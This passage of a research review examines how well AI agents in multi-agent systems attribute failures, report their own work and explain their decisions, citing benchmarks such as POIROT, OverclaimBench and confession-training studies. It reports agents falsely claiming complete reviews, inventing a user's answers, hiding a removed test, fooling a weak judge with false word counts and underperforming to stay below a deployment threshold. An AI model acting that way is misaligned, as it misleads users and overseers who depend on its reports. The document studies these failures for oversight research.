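| | Chief of rehabilitation | Chooses a suitable plan but makes it far too intensive |
| | Physiotherapist | Cites research selectively to justify too many sessions |
| | Sensor | Reports a deficit that conflicts with the patient's ability to walk |
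| | Parent | Uses medical literature to press for more sessions than the protocol allows |
| TradingAgents | Market analyst | Describes a rising share as a falling one |
| | Fundamentals analyst | Misreports revenue, margins and earnings |
| | News analyst | Invents a corporate scandal |
| | Bull researcher | Undermines the case for investing that it is supposed to make |
| | Safe analyst | Argues for maximum exposure instead of caution |
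| | Risk manager | Overrides the analysts' shared advice to reduce risk |

RehabTeam has 15 scenarios: each fault alone, nine pairs, and all five together. Running each scenario ten times gave 150 cases per model. TradingAgents has one fault per run and 17 runs per fault, for a total of 102 cases. An answer is correct only if it names all the faulty components and no others.

Because these faults are injected, they may be easier to recognise than natural mistakes. In *Auditing Failure Attribution*, Xu and Gao (2026) tested a simple classifier that reads each step in isolation, so it cannot check a step against the rest of the run. Using only the agents' reasoning, it found the injected error in 100% and 95% of runs in the two Who&When Pro systems that record that reasoning. On the AgentForesight test runs, a similar classifier located more of the injected errors than GPT-4.1 did (66% against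 48%) but fewer of the natural failures (20% against 55%).

Xu and Gao did not audit BLAME, but some of its faults may also be easy to recognise. The safe analyst, for example, openly argues against its own role. POIROT's Phase I instructions cite recommendations "opposite to their mandate" as an example of an error to describe, so the method may suit these faults particularly well.

### Results against a single evaluator

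The researchers compared POIROT with a single outside evaluator that ran on the same language model, read the whole log and gave its verdict in one call. They repeated the comparison with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS 120B and GPT-OSS 20B, using BLAME and 121 failed runs from the Who&When benchmark. The last column of the table shows results for a shorter version of POIROT, in which agents assess themselves and vote without seeing one another's reports.

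| Benchmark | Model | Single evaluator | Full POIROT | Shorter POIROT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who&When | DeepSeek | 30.6% | 57.9% | 55.4% |
| | GPT-OSS 120B | 40.5% | 53.7% | 47.9% |
| | GPT-OSS 20B | 36.4% | 50.4% | 49.6% |
| RehabTeam | DeepSeek | 17.3% | 42.0% | 63.3% |
| | GPT-OSS 120B | 32.0% | 29.3% | 46.7% |
| | GPT-OSS 20B | 12.7% | 18.7% | 30.7% |
| TradingAgents | DeepSeek | 53.9% | 66.7% | 85.3% |
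| | GPT-OSS 120B | 33.3% | 48.0% | 83.3% |
| | GPT-OSS 20B | 40.2% | 50.0% | 66.7% |

Full POIROT beat the evaluator in eight of the nine comparisons, and the shorter version beat it in all nine. The shorter version's lead was statistically significant in every case except GPT-OSS 120B on Who&When.

The size of the advantage is less certain than its existence. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues reported a gain of 2.8 points for GPT-OSS 120B on Who&When with an earlier release of the software, compared with 13.2 points here.

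These results also measure only attribution, because every run contained a fault and both the agents and the evaluator were told in their instructions that something had gone wrong. They therefore give no false alarm rate, and a company would still need another way to detect that a run had failed.

### Which phases help

To find out where the advantage came from, the researchers added the phases one at a time. At first, each agent voted after reading only its part of the log. The researchers then added the private self-assessment, the shared summary and finally the interrogation. The table gives the average accuracy across the three models.

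| Benchmark | Single evaluator | Vote from own log | With private self-assessment | With shared assessments | With interrogation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who&When | 36% | 54% | 51% | 51% | 54% |
| RehabTeam | 21% | 34% | 47% | 45% | 30% |
| TradingAgents | 42% | 62% | 78% | 42% | 55% |

Across the nine combinations of model and benchmark, private self-assessment added 8.6 points on average. Sharing the assessments then subtracted 12.9 points, and interrogation added 0.4.

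The largest improvement came when agents voted from their own logs, before any self-assessment. As a group, they were about 17 points more accurate than the single evaluator.

Self-assessment helped on both BLAME systems but slightly lowered accuracy on Who&When. Its largest benefit was on RehabTeam with DeepSeek, where accuracy rose from 32% to 63%. Without it, the agents identified the faulty sensor in one of ten runs and the parent in none, but with it they identified both every time. Correct attributions to the doctor, however, fell from seven to three.

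According to Dellibarda Varela and colleagues, a self-assessment phase helps when it leads agents to either blame one component or abstain. On TradingAgents with GPT-OSS 20B, nearly half of all votes changed from blaming a component to abstaining after the self-assessment. That removed many wrong accusations, and group accuracy rose from 37% to 67%. The agents also reread their logs during this phase, which may account for some of the gain. A control in which agents reread their logs without assessing themselves would separate the two effects.

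Interrogation had a small effect on average, but the effect varied widely. It lowered scores by 13 to 16 points on RehabTeam with every model but raised them by 30 points on TradingAgents with DeepSeek, where it partly undid the damage from sharing. Scores recovered there because the agents spread their suspicions more widely and stopped concentrating on the same wrong component. The average vote grew from two components to about three. Individual judgement did not improve, as exactly correct votes fell from 9% to 3%.

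Interrogation also used more tokens (the units of text that a language model processes) than any other phase. On TradingAgents, the full protocol used 78 to 111 times as many tokens as the single evaluator, and the shorter version used 14 to 23 times as many.

### Herding in the trading system

Nearly all of the average loss from sharing came from TradingAgents. Its accuracy fell 49 points with both DeepSeek (from 85% to 36%) and GPT-OSS 120B (from 83% to 34%), and about 13 points with the smaller GPT-OSS 20B.

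The trading runs contained background anomalies unrelated to the injected faults, and the researchers had chosen to leave these anomalies in. Agents working alone might notice one but usually voted for the component they considered most serious. The shared summary then showed them that several peers had flagged the same harmless anomaly. Many kept their original suspect and added the one their peers had flagged.

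This can replace a correct group answer with a wrong one. Suppose eight of the twelve agents correctly accuse the safe analyst and the other four accuse nobody. If all twelve add the fundamentals analyst to their votes after reading the summary, the fundamentals analyst becomes the group's answer, with twelve votes to the safe analyst's eight.

With DeepSeek, the group blamed the fundamentals analyst in 16 or 17 of the 17 runs for each of four faults that lay elsewhere. The group's accuracy fell from 100% to 6% on the risk manager's fault and from 100% to zero on the safe analyst's. With GPT-OSS 120B, the group converged on the market analyst instead, and 82% of votes kept the faulty component but added one that was not at fault.

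This is herding, because the agents converged after seeing one another's views. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues compare it to an informational cascade, in which people abandon their own evidence to follow those who chose before them. The trading agents, however, kept their evidence and added their peers' suspicion to it. Each vote still included the culprit, and the error would appear only in the total.

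Agreement was a poor sign of accuracy. Sharing made unanimous votes more common in all nine combinations. With DeepSeek on TradingAgents, the agents voted unanimously in 55% of cases, but the group was right in only 36%.

The experiment does not establish that sharing is usually this harmful. Sharing made little difference to average accuracy on Who&When and lowered it by two points on RehabTeam. A trading test with clean data would show how much of the loss depended on the distracting anomalies. The researchers also suggest removing the list of components flagged by several agents, or dividing each vote by the number of components it names, but they have not tested either change.

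### Insider knowledge or several readings?

Dellibarda Varela and colleagues conclude that agents can account for a group's failures if someone asks each agent independently. The results support asking agents separately instead of letting them confer first. It is harder to tell whether being part of the group gives agents an advantage over an outside evaluator, because POIROT collects several opinions and the evaluator gives only one.

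Several imperfect judgments can be more accurate together than any one of them if their errors differ. On TradingAgents with DeepSeek, 35% of the agents' individual votes after private self-assessment named exactly the right component. The single evaluator was right 54% of the time, and the agents' combined votes were right 85% of the time. The average agent was less accurate than the evaluator in seven of the nine combinations of system and model.

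That comparison is somewhat unfair to the agents because it counts an agent's vote as incorrect even if the agent saw nothing wrong and, as instructed, marked nobody. On RehabTeam with DeepSeek, individual agents were right in 30 to 34% of cases, compared with 17% for the evaluator, so their inside context may have helped there. In most tests, however, the agents had an advantage only after their votes were combined.

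Extra computing could also explain some of the agents' advantage, since even the shorter protocol used 5 to 23 times as many tokens as the evaluator on the BLAME systems. Token use was similar in one comparison, on RehabTeam with DeepSeek, where agents voting directly from their logs used about 24,000 tokens per case and the evaluator used 27,000. The agents were right in 32% of cases, compared with 17% for the evaluator. Using more tokens cannot explain that difference, but pooling three votes could.

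The scoring gave POIROT another advantage. The researchers gave the tally, but not the evaluator, the number of faults in each run, so the tally could return that many components. If the evaluator marked the faulty component and a working one, its answer was wrong, but if the agents marked the same two, the tally could discard the one with fewer votes. Knowing that exactly one of seven components failed reduces the possible answers from 128 to seven.

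The agents' inside knowledge is also easy to copy. To question an agent, POIROT calls a language model with that agent's instructions and its part of the log, and the model has no other memory of the run. On Who&When, the models answering the questions had not done the original work, since the benchmark appeared in May 2025 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash came out in September 2026. POIROT's gain on that benchmark must have come from the roles, the division of the log, the pooling of votes or the scoring, all of which an outside evaluator could use.

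The claim that one evaluator cannot process the whole record is also largely untested. On TradingAgents, the evaluator used about 21,000 to 40,000 tokens per case, which today's models can handle in one call, though they may still overlook details. Zhang and colleagues, who introduced Who&When, found that reading the whole log at once was best for naming the responsible agent, while reading it step by step was better for finding the exact step. They attribute the second result to models' difficulty in retrieving information from long texts. A full view may therefore help with the question POIROT is meant to answer, at least when the log is short.

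Two further controls would help separate these explanations. Researchers could run the outside evaluator as many times as there are agents, with enough randomness for its answers to vary, and combine the verdicts with the same tally. If the combined verdicts matched POIROT's performance, pooling would be enough to explain it. Researchers could also give each agent's part of the log to a new model without the role instructions, which would show whether the role itself contributes anything. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues ran neither control. Their evaluator made one call at temperature zero, the setting that minimises random variation.

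Researchers already pool the judgements of outsiders. *Agent Skills Can Be Harmful* (2026) has GPT-5.5 examine the same evidence three times and takes the majority verdict. In and colleagues merge explanations from several runs of an outside model before scoring them, and *DCFA* (2026) describes ECHO, an attribution method that seeks consensus among several perspectives. No one has compared these methods with POIROT on BLAME, so insiders might still beat an equally large panel of outsiders.

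### Did the faulty agent accuse itself?

POIROT's weights are based on the assumption that an agent's admission of fault is especially informative. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues do not report how often faulty agents accused themselves, but their counts for RehabTeam set some limits on that figure.

With GPT-OSS 20B and private self-assessment, the group correctly blamed the doctor in all ten runs where the doctor alone was at fault. But the doctor's own vote was exactly right in only three of the 150 runs (2%). So in at least seven of the ten runs, the group reached the right answer even though the doctor did not accuse itself alone.

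An even clearer case comes from GPT-OSS 120B before the self-assessment phase. The doctor marked nobody in 97% of its votes and was never exactly right, but the group identified the doctor in all ten runs. The chief of rehabilitation and the physiotherapist must have supplied nearly all of the evidence. These cases support asking the other agents, but they give little reason to expect a failing agent to report itself.

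### Faults that the agents missed

The bull researcher claimed to make the case for investing but concentrated on risks, and almost every method missed this fault. The single evaluator found it in two of 17 runs with DeepSeek and in none with the other models. The best result from any version of POIROT was four of 17. Other agents could easily mistake the bull researcher's focus on risks for balanced analysis. The safe analyst's call for maximum exposure departed much more obviously from its role, and the shorter protocol identified it every time.

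Combined faults were also hard to identify. When the physiotherapist and the sensor failed together on RehabTeam, the single evaluator never named both. Across all versions of POIROT and all three models, the agents named both once in 120 attempts. When all five components failed, the shorter protocol identified all five in four of ten runs with DeepSeek and in none with the GPT-OSS models.

The evaluator easily caught some failures that the agents usually missed. With GPT-OSS 20B, the shorter protocol never identified the fundamentals analyst's false figures, but the evaluator found them in 16 of 17 runs. On RehabTeam with GPT-OSS 120B, the evaluator correctly blamed both the physiotherapist and the parent in nine of ten runs, compared with one of ten for the shorter protocol.

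## Do agents report accurately what they did?

Agents' statements about their own actions are the easiest self-reports to check against a trace. They need checking because an agent can do real work and still report it falsely. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, describe an agent that merged some code changes, passed 225 tests, uploaded the result to the wrong copy of the project and reported "Done". The changes never reached the pull request (a proposal to merge code) that the user had asked it to update. Rerunning the tests would not have revealed the mistake. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) reports confirmed cases of all five models it tested falsely claiming completion, including in runs that earned a full pass.

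Cases like these are the best argument for believing only what a record confirms. A false report can look just like an accurate one, and readers can't tell them apart by the quality of the other work in the run. Reading 500 files also takes much longer than reading 20, but an agent can claim either in one sentence. But this rule requires someone to check every claim, which is worth the effort only if many reports are false.

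### OverclaimBench

Smyth and colleagues built OverclaimBench to measure how often agents misstate the scope of their work. It has five file-review tasks, each with planted defects.

| Task | What the agent has to write | Files | Planted defects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security audit | A brief on a billing service's main risks | 100 | 4 |
| Infrastructure review | A brief on the security of a system's configuration | 100 | 1 |
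| Release check | A recommendation on releasing a payments service | 221 | 4 |
| Proof review | A judgement on whether mathematical proofs are ready for sign-off | 240 | 3 |
| Sprint planning | A plan based on a software team's backlog | 519 | 3 |

Eight proprietary models ran in their developers' command-line tools, and four open-weight models ran in Anthropic's Claude Code. Each model did each task 20 times, except Gemini 3.1 Pro, which refused the three code reviews. This gave 1,140 runs. Agents were asked to explain how they had scoped their review, and nothing in the prompts pressured them to lie. Even the largest task filled only 76% of the smallest context window (the amount of text a model can process at once) among the proprietary models.

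Under the lenient test described earlier, a file counted as touched if the agent read at least one line of it. Lines read by subagents, which an agent launches to handle part of its task, also counted. An LLM judge, Claude Opus 4.8, then compared the delivered report with the list of untouched files. It recorded an explicit overclaim only if the agent claimed to have read files in full, had left at least one of them untouched, and gave no qualification that accounted for the untouched files.

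Agents left at least one file untouched in 774 runs, or 67.9%.

| Model | Incomplete runs | Gap admitted | Gap not mentioned | Full review claimed | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 61 | 25 | 0 | 36 | 41% |
| GLM-5.3 | 60 | 21 | 8 | 31 | 35% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 60 | 20 | 5 | 35 | 33% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 53 | 13 | 1 | 39 | 25% |
| Grok-4.6 | 82 | 20 | 54 | 8 | 24% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 57 | 10 | 5 | 42 | 18% |
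| Claude Sonnet 5 | 75 | 13 | 14 | 48 | 17% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 40 | 6 | 12 | 22 | 15% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 67 | 10 | 15 | 42 | 15% |
| GPT-5.6-terra | 82 | 8 | 46 | 28 | 10% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 59 | 3 | 22 | 34 | 5% |
| GPT-5.6-luna | 78 | 3 | 31 | 44 | 4% |
| All models | 774 | 152 | 213 | 409 | 20% |

Used to detect incomplete reviews, the final report had a recall of about 20%. In the other 80% of incomplete runs, the report was misleading, and about two-thirds of these misleading reports contained an explicit false claim. Grok-4.6 made few false claims but usually didn't mention that the review was incomplete, so counting only false statements would make its reports look much more reliable than they were.

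The false alarm rate is unknown because the judge put every complete run in one category, regardless of what its report said. Even with no false alarms, a report that mentions no gap would be weak evidence of a full review. There would be 988 such reports, 366 of them from complete runs, so a user who read one could raise their confidence that the agent had touched every file from 32% to 37%.

### Missed defects

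Agents that falsely claimed a full review missed 58.2% of the planted defects, compared with 32.4% for agents that touched every file. The false claim did not cause the misses. Agents that admitted their review was incomplete missed even more, 76.8%, partly because many admissions came from the proof review, where the defects were hard to spot. But an admission gives the user a reason to check the work again.

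Agents reported 83.2% of defects when all the relevant lines had entered their context, and 1.8% otherwise. Some of the remaining misses came from the proof review, in which Smyth and colleagues gave a model just the file with a faulty step. Some runs restated the step in its correct form, approved the proof and claimed to have checked it line by line. The trace shows that the model received every line, but cannot show whether it checked them.

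The tasks were deliberately demanding, and the researchers developed them mainly by testing Claude Opus. Simpler collections of files did not reliably produce the behaviour. The 67.9% therefore does not estimate how often agents skip files in everyday use. It also understates how much they skipped in these tasks, since agents read every distinctive line in only 19.3% of runs.

### Delegation and relayed claims

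In a separate experiment, Smyth and colleagues gave six Claude and GPT models the same five tasks, requiring subagents in 600 runs and prohibiting them in another 600.

| | Subagents prohibited | Subagents required |
|---|---|---|
| Average share of files touched | 86.9% | 97.3% |
| Planted defects reported | 49.9% | 69.6% |
| Incomplete runs | 342 | 195 |
| Incomplete runs that admitted the gap | 66 | 12 |
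| Incomplete runs with a misleading report | 276 (80.7%) | 183 (93.8%) |

Delegation made the reviews better and reduced the number of misleading reports by a third. However, when a review was still incomplete, agents disclosed this in only about 6% of cases, compared with about 19% without delegation. Reduced honesty may not explain the whole drop, because the reviews that remained incomplete probably had smaller gaps, which are easier to overlook.

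The experiment does not separate false reports by subagents from mistakes by the agent that combined them, but the code review illustrates how a subagent's false claim can end up in the final report. Worker B's tool calls stay in its own session record, so nothing in the coordinator's context contradicts the false claim. The coordinator repeats its workers' reports accurately, but the company receives a false total and cannot tell that half of it rests on an unchecked claim. An auditor needs the workers' traces, because comparing the total with the coordinator's own tool calls would not show whether it is correct.

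A claim can also become more certain as agents pass it on. Yang and colleagues describe a session about missing sound in which a delegated assessment suggested that one component might not be receiving audio. The final report stated as fact that the component carried no audio and that this caused the silence, although nobody had isolated the cause.

Some false claims end up in files that other agents rely on. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (2026), a study by the AI research organisation Transluce, describes a session in which a planning agent had to ask a user for decisions. Its question tool was broken, and all sixteen calls returned empty answers. The agent invented the user's choices and saved them in a file whose contents later agents would treat as settled. The user noticed only because the summary listed answers to questions they had never seen.

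Few studies directly measure the accuracy of relayed claims in live systems. Lei and Lei (2026), in *PASS Is a Claim, Not an Observation*, checked ten announcements of code fixes on a platform with 19 agents, and four failed the check. But one of the researchers operates the announcing account, three of the four fixes were in another file or directory, and the fourth failure was not reproducible. The result is better evidence of imprecise announcements than of how often agents lie.

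### Misreporting in real sessions

Transluce used an LLM judge to look for "overselling" in about 8,600 real coding sessions from the public SWE-chat collection and from its own staff. An agent oversells when its messages would give a reasonable user too favourable a picture of its work. The judge found severe overselling in 1.8% of the SWE-chat sessions and 0.1% of the staff sessions.

These rates look far lower than OverclaimBench's 80%, mainly because they count only severe cases. To be severe, a case had to be flagrant, such as an invented test result, or have serious consequences, such as untested code going live. A second model argued against each severe verdict, and unclear cases did not count. Overselling of any severity appeared in 34.7% of the SWE-chat sessions and 5.7% of Transluce's own.

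The denominators also differ. In OverclaimBench, 80% of incomplete runs had a misleading report, compared with 55% of all runs. Its tasks also made skipped work likely, while many real sessions are short or simple. OverclaimBench's judge received a list of untouched files, whereas Transluce found omissions hard to detect because its judge had to search the whole transcript for something missing.

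Human annotators found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37.2% of 435 work reports from SWE-chat (Yang and colleagues, 2026). Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, studied 20,574 sessions and extracted 16,118 episodes in which a developer corrected or objected to an agent. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, examined failed customer-service runs, where a database shows whether the agent made the booking or refund it announced.

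| Study | What counts | Out of | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smyth and colleagues | Gap denied or not mentioned | 774 incomplete reviews | 80.4% |
| Yang and colleagues | At least one false or unsupported claim | 435 work reports | 37.2% |
| Advani | Success claimed after a failure | 1,730 failed runs | 35.6% |
| Transluce | Any overselling | 4,788 SWE-chat sessions | 34.7% |
| Tang and colleagues | Inaccurate self-reporting | 16,118 episodes with developer pushback | 22.6% |
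| Transluce | Severe overselling | 4,788 SWE-chat sessions | 1.8% |

Yang and colleagues and Transluce got similar results, which is reassuring because one used human annotators and the other an LLM judge. But both drew on SWE-chat, a collection of logs that developers chose to publish, and one counted reports while the other counted sessions. Roughly a third is a reasonable estimate for that collection, but it may not hold elsewhere, since Transluce found a much lower rate in its own sessions.

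Yang and colleagues classified 339 claims that agents had withdrawn or corrected after a user challenged them. About 69% overstated what the work had achieved, for example by announcing that a fix worked when it failed under some conditions. Only 4% misstated which actions the agent had taken or when. Invented actions may be more common than this suggests, because a user quickly notices a broken feature but may never discover that an agent never opened a file it claimed to have read.

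Agents rarely corrected themselves in the conversations that Tang and colleagues studied. Of the 1,504 episodes of any kind with a visible resolution, the developer had to push back in 91.5%, and the agent fixed the problem unprompted in 3.0%.

Agents may be less likely to claim success falsely when the customer can immediately see the failure, such as a phone that still doesn't work. In the customer-service runs, Advani found that agents claimed success in 45 to 48% of failures in airline and retail tasks, where only the agent could change the records. The figure was 3% in telecom tasks, where a simulated customer could also check the state of the system. Telecom was the only setting of this kind, though, and its tasks differed in other ways.

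### Why reports mislead

Smyth and colleagues suspect that training rewards the appearance of success. If a grader sees a convincing report but cannot check the work behind it, a model may score better by claiming completion than by admitting a gap. Training could also lead to false reports without rewarding them. If the training tasks were easy enough that models finished everything they claimed to have finished, the rewards would not have distinguished doing the work from reporting it done, and models would begin to report unfinished work as done only later, on longer tasks.

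The evidence that training rewards cause agents to misreport their work is indirect. OpenAI attributed false claims by its earlier model o3 to graders that rewarded attempts that looked successful. Tang and colleagues found that inaccurate self-reporting made up a growing share of developers' objections between February 2025 and April 2026, while the share about faulty code fell. They suggest that training may favour correct code and task completion over honest reporting because honesty is harder to measure. Nobody has yet compared the reports of models trained identically except for such rewards.

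Another possible cause is lost context, where an agent loses track of what it has opened. The files in OverclaimBench fitted in the models' context windows, but a model may still have lost track of 519 documents. However, agents that had read less than a tenth of the material claimed a full review about as often as those that had read nearly all of it, whereas miscounting should mostly affect reviews that were nearly complete. Tang and colleagues attributed only 4.3% of all episodes to lost context, although they could not determine a cause for almost half of the inaccurate self-reports.

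Loose wording explains some of the milder cases. "I reviewed the repository" can mean that an agent searched it for likely problems. Transluce classed one report as a close call because the agent had listed a menu link under "Verified working" without being able to see the page. The agent had written the link and deployed the code, so the claim was a reasonable guess presented as a check. OverclaimBench partly allows for loose wording by counting only explicit claims of full reading, and it still found 409 overclaims.

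Other false reports are ordinary mistakes. One agent in Yang and colleagues' sample had six to-do files, created four more, and reported a total of 14 instead of 10. Each of these explanations may be true of some reports, but it is often impossible to tell from a trace which one applies.

### Do models have the information to report accurately?

In many cases, agents report accurately what they did, but not always. In one session published by Transluce, an agent noted in its reasoning that it had removed a failing test. Moments later, it told the user that the integration tests had been converted and did not mention the removal.

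Giving agents the facts does not ensure that they report accurately. *The Agent Knew* (Fayyazi, Kamal and Pedram, 2026) studied agents that took unauthorised actions and sought permission afterwards. Inserting the true activity log before the agents reported on these actions reduced the rate of false reports only from 80% to 71%.

It is harder to say whether a model "knows" that a report is misleading. The agents that silently corrected the faulty proof may have contained no representation of the error at all. More reasoning does not necessarily help either. The model with the highest rate of false success in Advani's customer-service runs, at 79% of failures, was Qwen3-Max-Thinking, which reasons before it answers. Its reasoning tended to argue that the action should have worked and did not check whether it had. (Written reasoning may itself be an unreliable guide to what produced an answer.)

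### Training models to confess

If ordinary rewards encourage favourable reports, one remedy is to ask for a second report and reward it only for honesty. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a test of this idea on a version of GPT-5 Thinking. After the model answers, a system message asks for a confession, in which the model lists the instructions its answer should have followed, assesses whether it followed each one, and notes any uncertainties. A separate reward model scores the confession for completeness and accuracy. This score never affects the reward for the main answer, so the model is not penalised for admitting that it cheated.

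In tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, the model broke its instructions and then failed to confess in an average of 4.4% of all cases. Recall, the share of violations that the model confessed, depends on how often it broke its instructions. It would be about 91% if the model did so in half of the cases, and 78% if it did so in a fifth. The comparable figure for OverclaimBench is 55%, the share of all runs that were both incomplete and misleading. The tasks were too different for the gap between 4.4% and 55% to measure the effect of confession training.

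OpenAI also tested whether the model would learn to deceive the judge that scored its confessions. It trained the model to write sentences of exact lengths and scored them with a weak judge that counted words poorly. The model learned to add false word counts, such as "(12)", after its sentences, and the judge became worse at spotting failures. The same judge scored the confessions, but they became more accurate, until the model admitted nearly all of its failures.

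Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, explain this result by comparing how likely the judge is to accept a true confession with how likely it is to accept a false denial. If a false denial would get past the judge half the time, honesty earns more reward as long as the judge accepts a true confession more than half the time. That should be easy to achieve, because the model can point to exactly what it did wrong and the judge has only one thing to verify.

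The argument depends on the judge catching enough false denials. If a judge saw Worker B's report but not its tool calls, it might accept "I read all 20 files" almost every time, and Worker B would gain nothing by confessing. The word-count experiment is encouraging because the judge was weak, but it could see the evidence of failure in the text, whereas an unopened file leaves no such evidence in the answer.

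In their follow-up, Barak and colleagues compared confessions before and after a newer round of training. Confessions changed little when the model had behaved well, but after misbehaving, the trained model was more likely to admit that it had failed an objective and less likely to say it was unsure. Results varied between tests and appeared to get worse in one where scoring above a threshold would stop the model from being deployed. In that test, the model often admitted giving wrong answers but did not say that it had done so to stay below the threshold.

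OpenAI reports that most failures to confess occurred when the model was confused about its instructions or had not noticed its mistake. Confessions are therefore better at revealing deliberate shortcuts than errors like the misread proof. They also follow a fixed format, so a model may answer honestly about the listed objectives but omit a problem they don't cover.

Related methods differ in what they train and when the admission appears:

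- Li, Phuong and Tan (2025), in *Spilling the Beans*, trained models to admit factual errors. The models then became more likely to reveal hidden objectives under questioning, even when their instructions pressed them to conceal these.
- *Split Personality Training* (2026) puts the honest reporter in a removable set of extra weights. These are switched off while the model does its main work, so training the reporter cannot change that work.
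- A project on OpenAI's alignment blog trains agents to call a reporting tool as the natural next step after covert misbehaviour, without waiting for someone to ask.

It is unclear how much of this honesty carries over to ordinary reports. OpenAI responded to o3's false claims by training later models on impossible tasks and rewarding them for admitting failure. The GPT-5.6 models came out after that change, but their reports were still misleading in 93.6% of incomplete OverclaimBench runs. The training clearly did not solve the problem, but without results for the same models before the change, we can't tell whether it had any effect. Smyth and colleagues did not question agents after their reports, so a useful next test would be to ask each agent for a confession and compare it with the trace.

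In a group of agents, the company would also have to ask the right one. OpenAI's method prompts a model to report on its own last answer. The coordinator in the code review could truthfully confess that it had relied on its workers' reports, but only Worker B has a record of the six unopened files.

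## Do agents report accurately why they decided?

When Worker A switched its vote to release, it said that the rounding fault was minor on closer inspection. If the other agents' votes caused the switch, that explanation is unfaithful even if the fault really is minor. Checking the fault therefore can't show whether Worker A accurately reported why it switched.

Other good qualities of an explanation don't show whether it accurately reports why the agent decided, either. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) separates faithfulness from legibility (a person can follow the text), coverage (the text contains all the reasoning the answer needed) and consistency (the text matches the answer). Worker A's explanation is legible and consistent with its vote.

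Researchers first tested the faithfulness of explanations on single models. In 2023, Turpin and colleagues gave models worked examples in which the correct option was always (A). The models began to favour (A), but their explanations justified it on other grounds and hardly ever mentioned the pattern. In the same year, Lanham and colleagues tested whether models' answers changed when their written reasoning was cut short or had mistakes inserted. On some tasks the answers seldom changed, which suggests that the models barely relied on their written reasoning for those tasks. Later experiments gave models hints and counted how often they acknowledged using them. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 39%, according to FoxxeLabs' *Cross-Industry AI Safety Coalition Warns of Shrinking Window for AI Reasoning Oversight*.

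In all of these studies, the experimenters planted an influence that a good reasoner should ignore or at least disclose. Deliberation between agents is harder to judge because another agent's argument can be a good reason to change a decision.

### Stopping agents before they explain

*Who Convinced Whom?* tests whether agents change their answers before or after they write their reasons. Three copies of a model debate each question for three rounds. For each response in which an agent changed its answer, the researchers went back to the point where the agent had read its peers' messages but written nothing. They added the opening of a final-answer line and measured how likely the model was to continue with each option. If the most likely option was the one the agent later wrote, the change was already fixed before the agent wrote its reasons.

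Agents also change their answers without hearing from their peers, so the experiment needed a control. In this "reflection" condition, the same agents answered the same questions for the same number of rounds but saw only their own previous answers.

| Model | Changes already fixed in debate | Changes already fixed in reflection | Average difference on the same questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 65.4% | 22.3% | 40.9 points |
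| Gemma-4-E4B | 48.5% | 12.6% | 35.9 points |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 52.4% | 35.4% | 15.6 points |

The last column covers only questions on which agents changed their answers in both conditions. Debate had the higher rate on 87% of these questions with Qwen and 86% with Gemma, but only 64% with Llama.

Two further controls, both on Qwen, replaced the agent's own reasoning with other text before forcing an answer. The first used a neutral sentence repeated to the same length. It made little difference (62.9% in debate and 15.6% in reflection), so the extra text alone does not explain the result. The second used reasoning the model had written about a different question, which cut the gap between debate and reflection from 43.0 points to 4.6.

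The researchers conclude that unrelated reasoning largely removes the effect of debate. But the debate figure fell only to 52.6%, while the reflection figure rose to 48.0%. A model without peers may tend to repeat its previous answer when stopped early, and unrelated text may disrupt that tendency. Many of the questions also have only two options, so a model that abandons its old answer must give the new one. These possibilities make the size of the gap uncertain, but they don't change the finding that in nearly two-thirds of Qwen's changes of answer, the model would have given its new answer before writing any explanation.

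### Does an early decision make the explanation false?

The readout shows what the model would answer if it had to answer at once, not a hidden opinion. In about a third of Qwen's changes and half of those by the other two models, this answer differed from the one the agent later gave, so the written reasoning may have contributed. An early decision can also rest on good reasons, because a model may weigh an argument while reading it and write down its reasoning afterwards.

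The researchers edited the peers' messages to find out what influenced the agents. Messages with only the reasoning shifted Qwen towards the peer's answer about twice as much as messages with only the answer, which suggests the agents were doing more than copying the peer's answer. However, the reasoning-only messages left out only the final-answer line, so the remaining argument may still have revealed the answer.

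Some other influences are harder to defend as reasons. Labelling a peer's response as the agent's own earlier one, without changing a word of it, multiplied the odds that the agent would favour that response's answer by 2.1 to 3.7, depending on the model. Moving the response to another place in the prompt had almost no effect. Saying that a peer had a strong rather than a poor track record also shifted answers, and did so more than saying that the peer was a professor rather than an ordinary member of the public.

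A faithful explanation would mention such influences where they mattered. In longer, twelve-round debates, Qwen agents referred to their peers only about a fifth of the time, while Llama agents did so 39% of the time at first and 60% by the end. These figures include responses in which the agent kept its answer and may have had no influence to report, so they do not measure how often explanations were unfaithful.

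For Worker A, the readout could show whether the switch came before the model wrote about its "closer inspection". If the model would already have voted for release right after reading the two messages, the switch came first. Only a rerun with the recommendations reversed could show whether the messages caused the switch.

### Agreement on wrong answers

Debate improved accuracy slightly and made shared mistakes more common. Compared with a majority vote on the agents' first answers, it raised accuracy by 1.2 points on Qwen and Gemma and by an inconclusive 0.5 points on Llama. The share of questions on which all three agents agreed on a wrong answer was higher after debate than after reflection in every model:

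- from 6.6% to 9.8% on Qwen
- from 11.8% to 19.2% on Llama
- by 3.6 points on Gemma.

Groups usually adopted the initial majority view. When agents began split two to one and ended unanimous, they settled on the initial majority's answer in 73 to 83% of cases. When the initial majority was wrong, Qwen and Llama groups ended unanimously on the same wrong answer 76% of the time, compared with 54% and 43% under reflection.

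Explanations make this kind of agreement look better founded than it is. When three agents agree, the trace contains three sets of reasons, which an auditor may mistake for three separate arguments. But by the twelfth round of debate, three agents counted for little more than one independent voter. If two of the agents adopted the answer before they began to write, their reasons are a poor guide to how the group reached it.

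The results come from three small open models and one debate procedure, and every agent in a group ran on the same model. Larger models may behave differently, but outsiders can't run these internal tests on closed models.

### Silent Dissent

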